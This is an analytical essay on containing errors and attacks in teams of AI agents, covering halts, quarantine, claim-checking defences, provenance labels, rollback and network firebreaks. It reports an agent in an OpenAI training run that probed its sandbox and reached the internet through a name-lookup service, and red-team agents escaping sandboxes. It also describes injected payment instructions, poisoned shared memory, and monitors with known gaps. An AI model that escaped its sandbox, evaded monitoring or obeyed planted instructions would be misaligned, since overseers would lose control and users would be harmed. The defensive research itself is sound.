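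Agents that know the threshold might also produce a magnet effect. Suppose an agent must place orders by 5 p.m., and its context shows that 20 of the permitted 25 alarms have occurred. It may skip its checks and place the orders now, which causes more errors and more alarms. There seems to be no published experiment on this. Keeping the count secret would help, but extending every deadline by the length of the halt would probably be more reliable. In the condition qH > s, that reduces H, the loss from being stopped. Investors rarely have this option, because their debts still fall due while the market is closed.

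### Restarting without a rush

Work continues to arrive during a halt. Let A be the rate at which new work arrives, C the system's capacity and T the length of the halt. The backlog at the end is AT, and the spare capacity available to clear it is C − A, so clearing it takes

AT / (C − A).

If the agents normally make 2,000 model calls a minute and the model service can handle 2,500, a 15-minute halt leaves a backlog of 30,000 calls, which takes an hour to clear. If the normal load is 95% of capacity, recovery takes 19 times as long as the halt. If all the agents restart at once and retry every call that fails, they may cause a retry storm.

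Software can release the agents in small groups and watch the error rate before it releases more. It can start with agents that only read data, move on to those whose actions are easy to reverse, and leave those that make payments until last. It should also discard tasks that no longer matter, such as a request for a delivery that was due during the halt.

A further step, modeled on the reopening auction, is to collect the agents' proposed actions and compare them before carrying any out. If three agents each propose ordering 10,000 parts to cover the same shortage, software can combine the proposals into one order for 10,000. If the agents restarted separately, the manufacturer might receive 30,000 parts. The comparison would not catch a false forecast that all three agents shared.

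### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI's pause is the clearest public example of people halting a large group of agents. It began with an agent in a training run on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account at length. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it tested its network access and found that the service that translated website names into addresses could reach the live internet. It then used that service to send questions to an outside chatbot.

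OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run, which was expected to stop automatically, kept going. Staff were then unsure whether it should have stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

OpenAI later widened the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said the halt would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent's questions did little damage by themselves, but once the first assumption had failed in one run, OpenAI could not be confident about the others, so it had reason to halt them too.

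News reports differ on what triggered the pause. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had probed government websites, but in passages quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI attributes it to the incident of 20 September. KQED describes it as the second pause in three months.

The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI gives its length as 11 days. That figure counts from the day of the incident, although the company decided on the wider halt later. Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them escape from sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate across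 boundaries. OpenAI says it patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

These findings suggest that extending the pause beyond the original repair was worthwhile, since fixing only the known gap would have left others open. But the evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organizations that it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

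OpenAI does not appear to have given a figure for the cost of the September pause. One definite loss is the model in the affected run, which the company said it would not train further. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* also reports this.

The pause that summer gives a better idea of the expense and delay involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face incident, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stronger security, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. Staff restarted work one workload at a time, prioritizing research on safety and alignment. This is close to a staged restart, although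 its purpose was to check each workload's security, not to prevent a rush.

### Automated shutdown

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping the company's research models. The system addresses the failure of the automatic stop in September. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, each new job registers and receives an identifier. The job sends this identifier whenever it requests output from a model, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the software rejects the request.

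This method works even if the job doesn't respond to an instruction to stop, which matters if the agent controls some of the software that runs the job. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that the delay arises because the software briefly stores the results of its permission checks. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

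An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time. Programs it has already started may also continue. CIOL notes that the research process can keep running without the model. A script that the agent has launched to copy files would therefore need a second control, such as cutting the sandbox's network connection.

Detection and judgement are still the slowest steps. Under rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. These steps and the 35-second shutdown could together take just over an hour. Control Room would have shortened the delay in September only if someone had decided to use it or a monitoring rule had triggered it.

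If Control Room itself fails, model output stops. This is safer for dangerous research, but it means that a failure in one service could cause a halt everywhere. If the service worked 99.9% of the time, the models would still stop for nearly nine hours a year. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

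### Planned pauses and proposed rules

Some pauses are planned rather than prompted by an incident. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research continued and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to work on safety and security. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security had not progressed enough by January. A planned delay avoids leaving actions half-finished and gives staff time to prepare, but it cannot address a fault in agents that are already running.

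Proposals for halts among many companies' agents are less developed. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests higher transaction costs and rate limits, which resemble a price band more than a market-wide halt. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, classifies markets of agents partly by how separate they are from the human economy. That separation would matter in a halt because a pause mostly delays agents' work if they trade only credits for computing time, but can interrupt the supply if they also buy food or electricity for people.

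Regulators have so far dealt mainly with single systems or with financial markets. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead financial firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Neither the Act nor the warning establishes who could stop agents belonging to several companies, or who would decide when to restart them.

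## Quarantine of suspect outputs

Quarantine is a much narrower response than a halt, which stops every agent because a few may be at fault. Software holds one suspect output, or one suspect agent, apart from the rest of the team until a person or program has checked it. The other agents keep working, so a false alarm delays one message rather than the whole team's work.

### Holding a message

Suppose the forecasting agent sends the procurement agent a short report. It puts last month's sales at 10,200 units, predicts demand of 105,000 next month and tells the procurement agent to order materials today. Quarantine software between the two agents handles the report in four steps:

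1. It intercepts the report before the procurement agent reads it.
2. It splits the report into parts that it can check separately, here two claims and an instruction.
3. It compares each part with information it has already confirmed, such as sales records and purchasing rules.
4. It decides what to do with each part.

At the last step, the software can release the sales figure, which matches the records. It can label the forecast as unconfirmed and send it on, hold it until somebody has looked at the chart, return it to the forecasting agent for correction, or discard it. Labeling is the weakest of these measures because the procurement agent may ignore the label.

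Splitting the report lets the useful parts through, but it can remove context. If the forecasting agent wrote that demand would reach 105,000 "only if the promotion goes ahead", the software has to keep the condition attached to the number.

### When to quarantine the agent

Quarantining a single output leaves the agent that produced it running. That is reasonable after one mistake, but a forecasting agent that misread a chart still has the chart in its context and may repeat the wrong number in its next report. A compromised agent can reword a blocked message until it passes.

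Quarantining an agent means blocking all its messages, suspending its permissions and keeping its context for inspection. It also means losing the agent's good work and moving its tasks to other agents, which may become overloaded. If an agent sends 50 messages an hour and one is bad, quarantining it loses 49 good messages an hour. If 25 are bad, replacing the agent probably takes less work than checking everything it writes.

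A sensible rule is to quarantine the output first, then the agent if its outputs keep getting flagged. As with the circuit breakers described earlier, a threshold of five flags in 20 messages would rarely catch a healthy agent. Some outputs, such as an attempt to send a password outside the company, justify quarantining the agent immediately. Quarantining an agent has to include any helpers it has started, since they may have the same instructions and permissions.

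### A record of confirmed claims

Xie and colleagues built and tested a version of this procedure that leaves the links between agents unchanged. Their software records every claim, which agent made it, when, and which other claims support or contradict it. It separates confirmed claims from unverified ones. Every new claim starts out untrusted, whichever agent made it.

A language model splits each message into single claims. A much smaller model then compares each claim with the confirmed part of the record and gives it one of three labels:

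- Green means that the claim follows from confirmed claims. The software releases it and records it as confirmed.
- Red means that the claim contradicts a confirmed claim. The software blocks it and attaches the conflicting evidence.
- Yellow means that the record neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

New information is usually classed as yellow because it does not follow from the record. The operator therefore chooses how much checking yellow claims receive.

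| Policy | Treatment of yellow claims |
|---|---|
| Low-intervention | Send them all on with a tag that marks them as uncertain |
| Balanced | Check those from influential agents, such as one that summarises the others' work, and tag the rest |
| Strict | Check them all |

To check a claim, the software searches for outside evidence and uses a language model to judge it. It then marks the claim green or red, or leaves it yellow if the evidence does not settle the question. Yellow claims are passed on with a tag but are never added to the confirmed record.

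If a message contains a red claim, the software returns the whole message to its author with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. A cap on rewrites prevents an endless exchange. Once the author reaches the cap, the software removes the claims that are still red and sends the rest, with a high-risk tag on any yellow claims.

The forecast of 105,000 units would probably be marked yellow, since a forecast can differ from last month's sales without contradicting them. Under the low-intervention policy, it would reach the procurement agent with a tag. The same would probably happen under the balanced policy, because the forecasting agent is at the start of a chain and does not combine other agents' work. Under the strict policy, the system would search for evidence, but it would catch the mistake only if it found the data behind the chart. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base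 for their own experiments, so a manufacturer would need one that covered its own business.

The labels can also be wrong. On human-labelled claims, the small model gave a green label to 2.3% of the claims that should not have received one. GPT-4o-mini, a larger model, did so for 20.5%, although it chose the right label slightly more often overall. The small model is safer for deciding what to release unchecked, but one in five of its green labels was still wrong. These percentages are rough, as they are consistent with a test set of only about 50 claims.

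### Results and costs

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with three kinds of task and three ways of wording a planted claim. They counted a run as safely completed if its final product was usable and free of the claim.

They compared their software with three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks whether each handover between agents follows a permitted route.

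| Defence | Runs without infection | Runs safely completed | Tokens per safe run | Estimated tokens per safe result, with failed runs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 40,000 |
| Low-intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 24,000 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 34,000 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 62,000 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 181,000 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 83,000 |

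AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the false claim out of most final products, but those products were rarely usable. An agent that receives a placeholder instead of a report can't adopt the report's errors, but it may not be able to do its job either. Xie and colleagues adapted both defences to this setting themselves, so specialists in those tools might have got better results.

The published token counts are averages over only the runs that ended safely. The last column divides each count by the share of safe runs, which assumes that failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones. On this estimate, self-reflection uses more tokens per safe result than the low-intervention policy, even though it uses fewer per run. The strict policy produces two more safe results per hundred runs than the balanced policy but uses nearly twice as many tokens. Safe runs also took longer with more checking,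 averaging 150 seconds under the low-intervention policy and 218 under the strict one.

Some kinds of claim got through more often than the averages suggest. When the planted claim sounded like company policy, the low-intervention policy kept it out of only 58% of LangGraph runs, compared with 86% under the balanced policy. When the claim sounded like an urgent security fix, all three policies kept it out of 77% of runs, so the extra checking did not help.

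Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict version to see which ones mattered. When the software did not split messages into claims, 40% of runs stayed free of infection, and when it did not label and check claims, 14.4% did. When it labelled and checked claims but did not block them or return them for correction, only 3.1% did, compared with 2.2% with no defence. That version used almost five times as many tokens as no defence. Logging suspicious claims may help an investigator later, but it does almost nothing to contain them.

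In the spread model fitted to the AutoGen mesh runs, the low-intervention policy cut the transmission rate β from 0.26 to 0.05. The share of agents that ended up with the claim fell from 76% to 17%. But βρ still exceeded δ by 0.15, so in the early stages the claim grew by about 15% a round. At that rate it doubles in about five rounds, compared with less than one and a half without the defence. That is enough protection for a short task, but agents that keep talking for days would need more.

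Every run in these tests contained a planted claim, so the results do not show how often the software would delay correct messages in ordinary work.

### False alarms

False alarms can take up most of the time spent reviewing held messages. Suppose a company's agents send 1,000 messages an hour, of which 10 are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad messages and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It holds 9 bad messages and about 49 good ones, and misses one bad message. Fewer than one in six of the roughly 58 held messages are bad.

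If a system quarantines about 58 messages an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one, a single checker can clear 30 an hour, so the queue grows by 28 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, about 224 messages are waiting, and a new one would wait about seven and a half hours.

| Arrangement | Messages held an hour | Bad messages among them | Checking time an hour | Bad messages delivered an hour |
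|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 58 | 9 | 117 minutes | 1 |
| Wrongly flag 1% of good messages instead of 5% | 19 | 9 | 38 minutes | 1 |
| Add an automatic review that clears 90% of held good messages and 10% of held bad ones | 13 | 8 | 26 minutes | 2 |
| Check only the 100 messages that lead directly to a payment or order | 6 | 1 | 12 minutes | 9 |

The last row assumes that bad messages are equally common among payments and orders. It leaves nine bad messages an hour in circulation, but none of them can directly cause money to be spent. If one later leads to an order, the software checks that order. This seems a reasonable choice for a company with few staff, provided that its agents can't do serious damage in other ways.

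Checking claims separately can increase the number of false alarms. If a message contains eight correct claims and the software wrongly labels 1% of correct claims red, it will label at least one claim red in 7.7% of such messages. In Xie and colleagues' design, a single red claim sends the whole message back.

The company also needs a rule for messages that nobody has checked in time. If the software releases them automatically, an attacker can fill the queue with harmless but odd messages and wait for a harmful one to be released unchecked. If it never releases them, flooding the queue stops the company's work. The software could release low-risk messages with a label after an hour and continue to hold anything that leads to a payment.

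### Attackers and the agents they mislead

Once an attacker controls one agent, honest agents may start to repeat that agent's claims. Most defences classify agents as either good or bad, so they have no proper category for an honest agent that has been persuaded of something false. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-GUARD* that these infected agents need different treatment from the original attackers.

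The first experiment tested a defence that dealt only with the attackers. After three rounds, attacks through agents' memories succeeded 11% more often than when the defence also dealt with infected agents. For attacks through tools, the difference was 30%. The infected agents had kept spreading the attacker's message without further help.

INFA-Guard's detector is a graph neural network, a model that combines information about each agent with information about the agents connected to it. For each agent, it uses a numerical summary of the latest message, how much that summary has changed since the previous round, and its average so far. An honest agent that has just adopted a false claim should show a shift between rounds. The detector gives each agent one score for being an attacker and another for being infected.

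The detector also uses the connections between agents. An infected agent must have received the claim from a neighbour, so at least one neighbour must be an attacker or infected too. If the detector flags an agent whose neighbours all appear healthy, it either clears that agent or rechecks the neighbours.

INFA-Guard replaces each attacker it detects with a copy of the agent it considers least likely to be an attacker. It keeps infected agents in the team and quarantines only their outputs, using a language model to remove harmful content from their replies.

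Zhou and colleagues tested this with two models and three kinds of attack: misleading prompts, misused tools and poisoned memories. They ran the prompt attacks on three sets of questions, making five tests per model. Across the ten combinations of model and test, the share of agents giving harmful or wrong answers after three rounds averaged 43% with no defence and 10% with INFA-Guard. G-Safeguard, the strongest rival on average, reduced it to 16%. One other rival, AgentSafe, did better than INFA-Guard in a single combination. Without retraining, the detector also cut the share from 17.3% to 9.2% in a team of 50 agents. It added less than 10% to the number of tokens that the agents' models read and wrote.

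Xie and colleagues' defence adds far more tokens than INFA-Guard, but the two were tested on different tasks and attacks, so the results don't show which gives more protection for the tokens it uses. INFA-Guard also has drawbacks besides token use. It needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and it has to observe at least one round of messages before it can judge any agent, so it can't prevent damage from actions taken in that round, such as placing an order.

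Replacing an agent is also harder in many real teams than in these tests, where agents mostly answered the same question and voted. INFA-Guard replaces an agent with a copy of a healthy one, including its model, role, memory and tools. A copy of the planning agent can't do the procurement agent's job, and it would carry over any false claim the detector had missed in the planning agent's memory. The manufacturer would do better to keep a clean backup of each role.

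### Tracing a cascade to its source

CASPIAN, the detector that Venkatesh and colleagues built to raise an alarm from patterns of influence, is also meant to identify which agents are responsible. It reuses its influence estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and actions. The following table gives the range of its accuracy across two sets of attacks and three agent frameworks.

| What CASPIAN identifies | How it chooses | Correct |
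|---|---|---|
| Origin | Strongest influence on others when the suspicious pattern begins | 73–86% |
| Amplifier | Most influence on others relative to the influence it receives | 69–81% |
| Bridge | Largest product of influence received and influence passed on | 65–73% |
| All three agents | All three choices match | 33–51% |
| Main channel | Strongest channel along each of the likeliest paths | 80–89% |

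CASPIAN caught 61% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate when it used messages alone, compared with 79% when it used all four channels. A false forecast that spreads through a shared folder, for example, would leave little trace in the agents' messages.

The accuracy is high enough to help an investigator decide where to look first, but too low for software to remove agents automatically. A program that quarantined the supposed origin would pick the wrong agent in 14% to 27% of cases. Bridges are even harder to identify, because "influence" here means only that one agent's activity helps predict another's, so a busy coordinator scores highly even if it has passed on nothing false.

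These figures come from attacks that succeeded. CASPIAN identified the agents an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns after an attack took hold. It does not correct anything itself, but it could direct another defence's more resource-intensive checks to the agents and channels that most need them.

### Tracking data by its source

The defences so far depend on recognising something wrong in what agents write or do, so an attacker who finds wording that looks normal can get past them. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) develops an approach that tracks where text came from and ignores how it looks.

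In the earlier example, a supplier's web page hides a request for payment to a new account. The program that fetches the page labels it "untrusted". When an agent copies the account number from the page, the number carries the same label, and so does anything the program calculates from it. The payment tool rejects any account number with that label, however plausible the request.

Quarantine is harder with language models because untrusted text may affect everything a model writes after reading it. One solution uses two models. The first plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The second reads that text and can only return values, such as a date or an account number. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language in which a program can start a separate conversation with a model, or clear the current one, to keep untrusted text away from later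 decisions.

Tracking labels correctly is difficult. Garby and colleagues give an example that defeats CaMeL, a leading system of this kind. In a version of their example, a program sets a note to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the note never changes, so CaMeL never labels it as secret. The program may then email the note to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is high.

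CaMeL's retries can also leak secrets, because the code that restarts a blocked program is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no fact about it, and enough retries reveal the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof about their own language. It shows that untrusted inputs can't alter results that the program labels as trusted, though they can affect whether the program finishes. A program can override an integrity label only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find.

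An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in tests on simulated banking work. The tests used three models and 16 tasks, with nine attacks on each task. CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs when its policy checks were on, but it finished only 37.5% of the ordinary tasks, roughly half as many as the new agent.

The near-perfect score is less impressive because only about a third of the combinations of task and attack tested the labels. In the rest, the agent made its plan before it read any hostile text, and the plan never used the tool that the attacker needed.

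Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. The attacker replaced the contents of the file. The agent had to override the "untrusted" label to do the task, and it then paid the attacker. The manufacturer has the same problem with invoices, since a new supplier's account number has to come from the supplier. A person could confirm the number by telephone before anyone removes the label.

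Garby and colleagues tested single agents. In a team, every message, shared file and tool would have to preserve the labels, and a single program that dropped them would pass on unlabelled data. Source labels also do little to catch honest mistakes. The misread chart came from the company's own records, so the forecast of 105,000 units would count as trusted.

### Cleaning up

If the procurement agent has already used the false forecast, blocking further copies does not undo its orders. Yang and colleagues say recovery involves finding everything that came from the bad claim, withdrawing permissions that agents passed on because of it, repairing stored data, and verifying that the system is sound again.

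Suppose someone notices the mistake on Wednesday, two days after the forecast. By then the agents have ordered materials, scheduled extra shifts, booked trucks and saved the forecast in a shared folder. If the software recorded which outputs relied on which claims, it can trace the forecast's effects to each of these. Xie and colleagues' software can also reconstruct its record from old message logs, so it could help a team that was not running the defence at the time.

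Such a record will miss some connections. The planning agent may have postponed another product because it expected the factory to be full, without mentioning the forecast. Suppose the team has produced 200 outputs since Monday and 30 of them depend on the false number. Redoing those 30 is much cheaper than redoing all 200. But if the record has a 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one bad output survives is

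1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The alternative is to restore the whole team to its last saved state before the forecast. This removes all 30 bad outputs from storage, along with 170 good ones. If the team saves its state every six hours, it also loses an average of three hours' work from before the mistake. A selective repair makes sense for an accidental error with modest consequences. After an attack, a full rollback is usually safer, because the attacker may have altered the record or planted something else.

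In either case, the rollback has to go back to the first use of the bad claim, which may be well before the first alarm. The manufacturer should stop the forecasting agent, then correct the shared folder, and only then restart the other agents, which would otherwise read the old number again.

A rollback can't undo actions outside the system, like sending out a truck. Somebody has to find a remedy for these, such as cancelling an order, returning materials or paying a supplier's cancellation fee. The software can at least list the actions that need a remedy, starting with the orders that the manufacturer can still cancel free of charge.

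Delay makes all of this harder. Xie and colleagues found that an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work had built up before a correction at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. These counts are limited evidence of added difficulty, because they will almost always rise with time and do not measure how much harder the later corrections were to carry out.

Their explanation is still plausible. A late correction contradicts a purchase order, a factory schedule and a shipping plan that all agree with one another, rather than the single statement it would have contradicted earlier. The work to redo can also grow much faster than it did in their test. If every output feeds two new ones in the next round, a single bad forecast has affected 7 outputs after two rounds, 31 after four and 127 after six, counting the forecast itself.

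A record of confirmed claims can make an error harder to correct. If the software has wrongly confirmed the forecast of 105,000 units, the true figure of 10,500 will contradict the record, so the software will label it red and send it back to its author for rewriting. An operator therefore needs a way to withdraw a confirmed claim and recheck whatever relied on it. Xie and colleagues do not describe one.

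## Firebreaks: cutting links between groups and the coordination this costs

A firebreak confines a fault, whatever it is, to one group of agents by removing that group's links to other groups. Unlike quarantine, it doesn't depend on a person or program recognising that an output is suspect. Removing the links also blocks useful messages, so the main question is how much coordination a team gives up for a given amount of containment.

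### Cleared ground in a forest

A forest fire that reaches the bare soil of a firebreak has nothing to burn there, although wind can still carry embers across.

A plantation owner who cuts a firebreak gives up growing land before any fire starts. Suppose a square plantation covers 100 hectares, and two strips, each 20 metres wide, divide it into quarters. The strips take up about 4 hectares. A fire that burns everything it can reach destroys 24 hectares instead of 100. If the chance of one fire before harvest is p, the expected loss is 100p hectares without the strips and 4 + 24p with them, so the strips are worthwhile if p exceeds about 5%.

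Crews also clear lines while a fire is burning. If a line takes five hours to clear and the fire advances one kilometre an hour, the crew has to start more than five kilometres ahead of it and let the trees in between burn. An emergency line has no drawbacks in years without a fire, but more trees are lost when one comes, and the crew has to guess which way the fire will go.

Designers of agent teams have the same choice. They can leave groups unlinked from the start, which is a standing firebreak, or have software cut the links after an alarm.

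### Twelve agents in three factories

Suppose the manufacturer runs three factories, each with its own forecasting, procurement, planning and logistics agents. At first, all twelve agents read one another's output, so the network has (12 × 11)/2 = 66 two-way links and a spectral radius ρ of 11.

The manufacturer then removes most of the links between factories. The four agents in each factory stay fully linked, which takes 6 links per factory. Each planning agent also acts as a liaison, and the three liaisons read one another. This leaves 18 + 3 = 21 links.

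The symmetry of the new layout makes ρ easy to find. Give every liaison the value x and every other agent the value y. A liaison reads two other liaisons and three colleagues, while an ordinary member reads its liaison and two colleagues. The eigenvalue must therefore satisfy

ρx = 2x + 3y and ρy = x + 2y.

Together these give (ρ − 2)² = 3, so ρ = 2 + √3, or about 3.73.

An error grows when β/δ, the ratio of transmission to recovery, exceeds 1/ρ. This threshold rises from 1/11, or 0.09, when all twelve agents are linked to 1/3.73, or 0.27, in the three linked factories. If an error crosses a given link 5% of the time in each round and an agent drops it 25% of the time, the ratio is 0.2. The error then initially grows by 30% a round when all twelve agents are linked, but shrinks by about 6% a round in the three linked factories.

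The rates that Xie and colleagues fitted to meshes (β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025) are less favorable than those in that example. Their ratio is about 15, far above both thresholds, so the error grows in either layout, though the cuts still slow it down. The table below applies the update rule from the first section to an error that starts with an ordinary member of one factory.

| Rounds | Agents holding the error, all linked | Agents holding the error, three linked factories |
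|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 11.7 | 11.2 |

The error reaches almost everyone in both cases, but takes about seven rounds instead of two. The delay matters a lot if the task ends after three rounds or a person reads the output between rounds.

The calculation assumes that β stays at 0.37 after the cuts. If the cuts raised β to 0.92, the value fitted to chains, βρ would fall only from 4.1 to 3.4, and most of the improvement would disappear.

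### How much slower the factories agree

The twelve agents also need to agree on some things, such as how to divide next month's production. Suppose each agent i holds an estimate xᵢ of total demand and repeatedly moves it a little toward the estimates it reads:

change in xᵢ = ε · Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ).

The sum runs over the agents linked to agent i, and ε is a small step size. How fast the estimates converge depends on a second table of the network, called the Laplacian, which has each agent's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two agents are linked. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because estimates that already agree don't change. The next smallest is the algebraic connectivity, μ. The slowest-shrinking part of the disagreement shrinks by a factor of about e^(−εμ) at each step, so a larger μ means faster agreement. If μ is zero, the network is in separate pieces that never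 converge with one another.

When all twelve agents are linked, μ is 12. In the three linked factories, the disagreement that lasts longest is between factories. Let one factory's liaison differ from the overall average by x and its other members by y. The other two liaisons' differences must add up to −x, so the eigenvalue satisfies

6x − 3y = μx and y − x = μy.

These give (6 − μ)(1 − μ) = 3. The smaller solution is μ = (7 − √37)/2, or about 0.46. If the fully linked team halves its disagreement in one minute, the three factories need about 26 minutes. This slower agreement comes with a threefold improvement in containment, measured by the critical ratio.

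Agreement is slower partly because the factories send fewer messages. If they used each of their 21 links about three times as often, they would send as many messages as the original 66 links carried, and agreement would be only about eight times slower. But the error would also have three times as many chances to cross each link. If corrections happen on a fixed schedule, as when software restarts agents every hour, the extra messages would cancel the whole improvement in containment.

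Averaging is only a rough model of what language-model agents do, and it can overstate how much cutting links slows them down, because a sensible procedure can recover much of the lost speed. Each liaison can collect four estimates, exchange factory averages with the others and report the result. The company then has an exact average after three rounds of messages, compared with one round when everybody is linked.

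In other respects the model overstates how well agents coordinate. Agents can't average a choice between two suppliers, and a liaison that summarises its colleagues' views may leave out the reasons for them. Agents can also agree quickly on a wrong answer. If eleven agents estimate demand at 10,500 units and one at 105,000, all twelve converge on the average, 18,375.

### Which links to cut

Few real networks are this symmetrical, so an engineer needs a way to compare links. A standard approximation uses the eigenvector that belongs to ρ, which gives each agent i a weight uᵢ. The weight is large for agents whose neighbours are themselves well connected. With the weights scaled so that their squares add up to one, removing the two-way link between agents i and j lowers ρ by roughly 2uᵢuⱼ.

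In the three factories, the weight is 0.41 for a liaison and 0.24 for an ordinary member. A link between two liaisons therefore scores 0.33, one between a liaison and a colleague 0.19, and one between two ordinary members 0.11, so the approximation ranks links between liaisons as the best to cut. The actual reduction from removing one of these links is 0.27 rather than 0.33, because the formula is accurate only for small changes.

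An engineer who followed this score alone would make a poor trade, as the third row of the table shows.

| Layout | Links | ρ | Critical β/δ | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve linked | 66 | 11 | 0.09 | 12 |
| Three factories, all liaisons linked | 21 | 3.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| As above, with one liaison link removed | 20 | 3.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| All liaisons linked, members linked only to their own liaison | 12 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
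| Three isolated factories | 18 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

Removing one liaison link reduces ρ by 7% but more than halves the speed of agreement. Removing the nine links between ordinary members reduces ρ to 3 and doesn't change the algebraic connectivity, because agreement is slowest between factories. On these two measures, the fourth layout is better than the second.

It has drawbacks that neither measure captures. Members can no longer check one another's work, every message inside a factory depends on the liaison, and an error that starts with a liaison reaches its colleagues directly. Isolating the factories gives the same ρ as the fourth layout, but it also guarantees that no error can reach more than four agents through messages.

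The best groups for containing faults may not match a company's organisation chart, because faults can spread between agents that aren't supposed to work together. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems*, propose drawing boundaries from the way disturbances actually spread. They look for the grouping in which a disturbance tends to stay in the group where it started, measured by how closely the disturbance's pattern across groups at one moment matches its pattern some time later. For agents, an engineer could plant a harmless marker with each agent in turn, record whose output changes, and choose groups that the marker tends not to leave.

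That test could also reveal paths missing from the diagram of message links. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines one such path in teams of three agents that debate a question for two rounds. When a team solves a task, the system saves a record of the collaboration in shared memory. Before a later debate, it gives every agent the three most similar records. A malicious member can plant a false "correction" in a record, then tell the others during a later task that it applies. If the manufacturer's factories share a memory like this, the correction can spread between them even when every message link is closed.

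### An experiment with springtails

The idea that groups with few links between them contain damage goes back to ecologists in the 1970s, according to Sales-Pardo (2017) in *The Importance of Being Modular*, who notes that experimental evidence had been lacking. Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) provided some using springtails, which are tiny soil animals, in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations*.

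Hundreds of springtails moved freely through a network of connected patches. The researchers sharply reduced the population of one patch and used image recognition to count the animals in the others. *Networks on the workbench*, an earlier conference abstract (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), compares patches the same number of steps from the damaged one. Those in the same module (a tightly connected group) as the damaged patch ended up with fewer animals than those in other modules, so the module boundary mattered as well as the distance. In highly modular networks, the damage did not spread beyond the module where it started.

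The 2014 abstract reported no loss in total population. The 2017 paper did find one in simulations, where modular networks grew less well without disturbances and did better only when disturbances occurred. The plantation owner faces the same trade-off, since a permanent firebreak is worth having only if there are enough fires.

For agents, the experiment supports the general structure but not any particular number, because springtails move between patches while agents copy claims.

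### Cutting links during an outbreak

An emergency cut keeps all 66 links open in normal times, so it avoids the slower agreement, but it may come too late. Suppose β is 0.37 and the software closes every link between factories as soon as it detects an error. In the fully linked team, eight agents in other factories read the faulty agent's first message. The chance that at least one of them adopts the error in the first round is 1 − 0.63⁸, or 97.5%. The software would have to close all 48 links between factories before that round ended.

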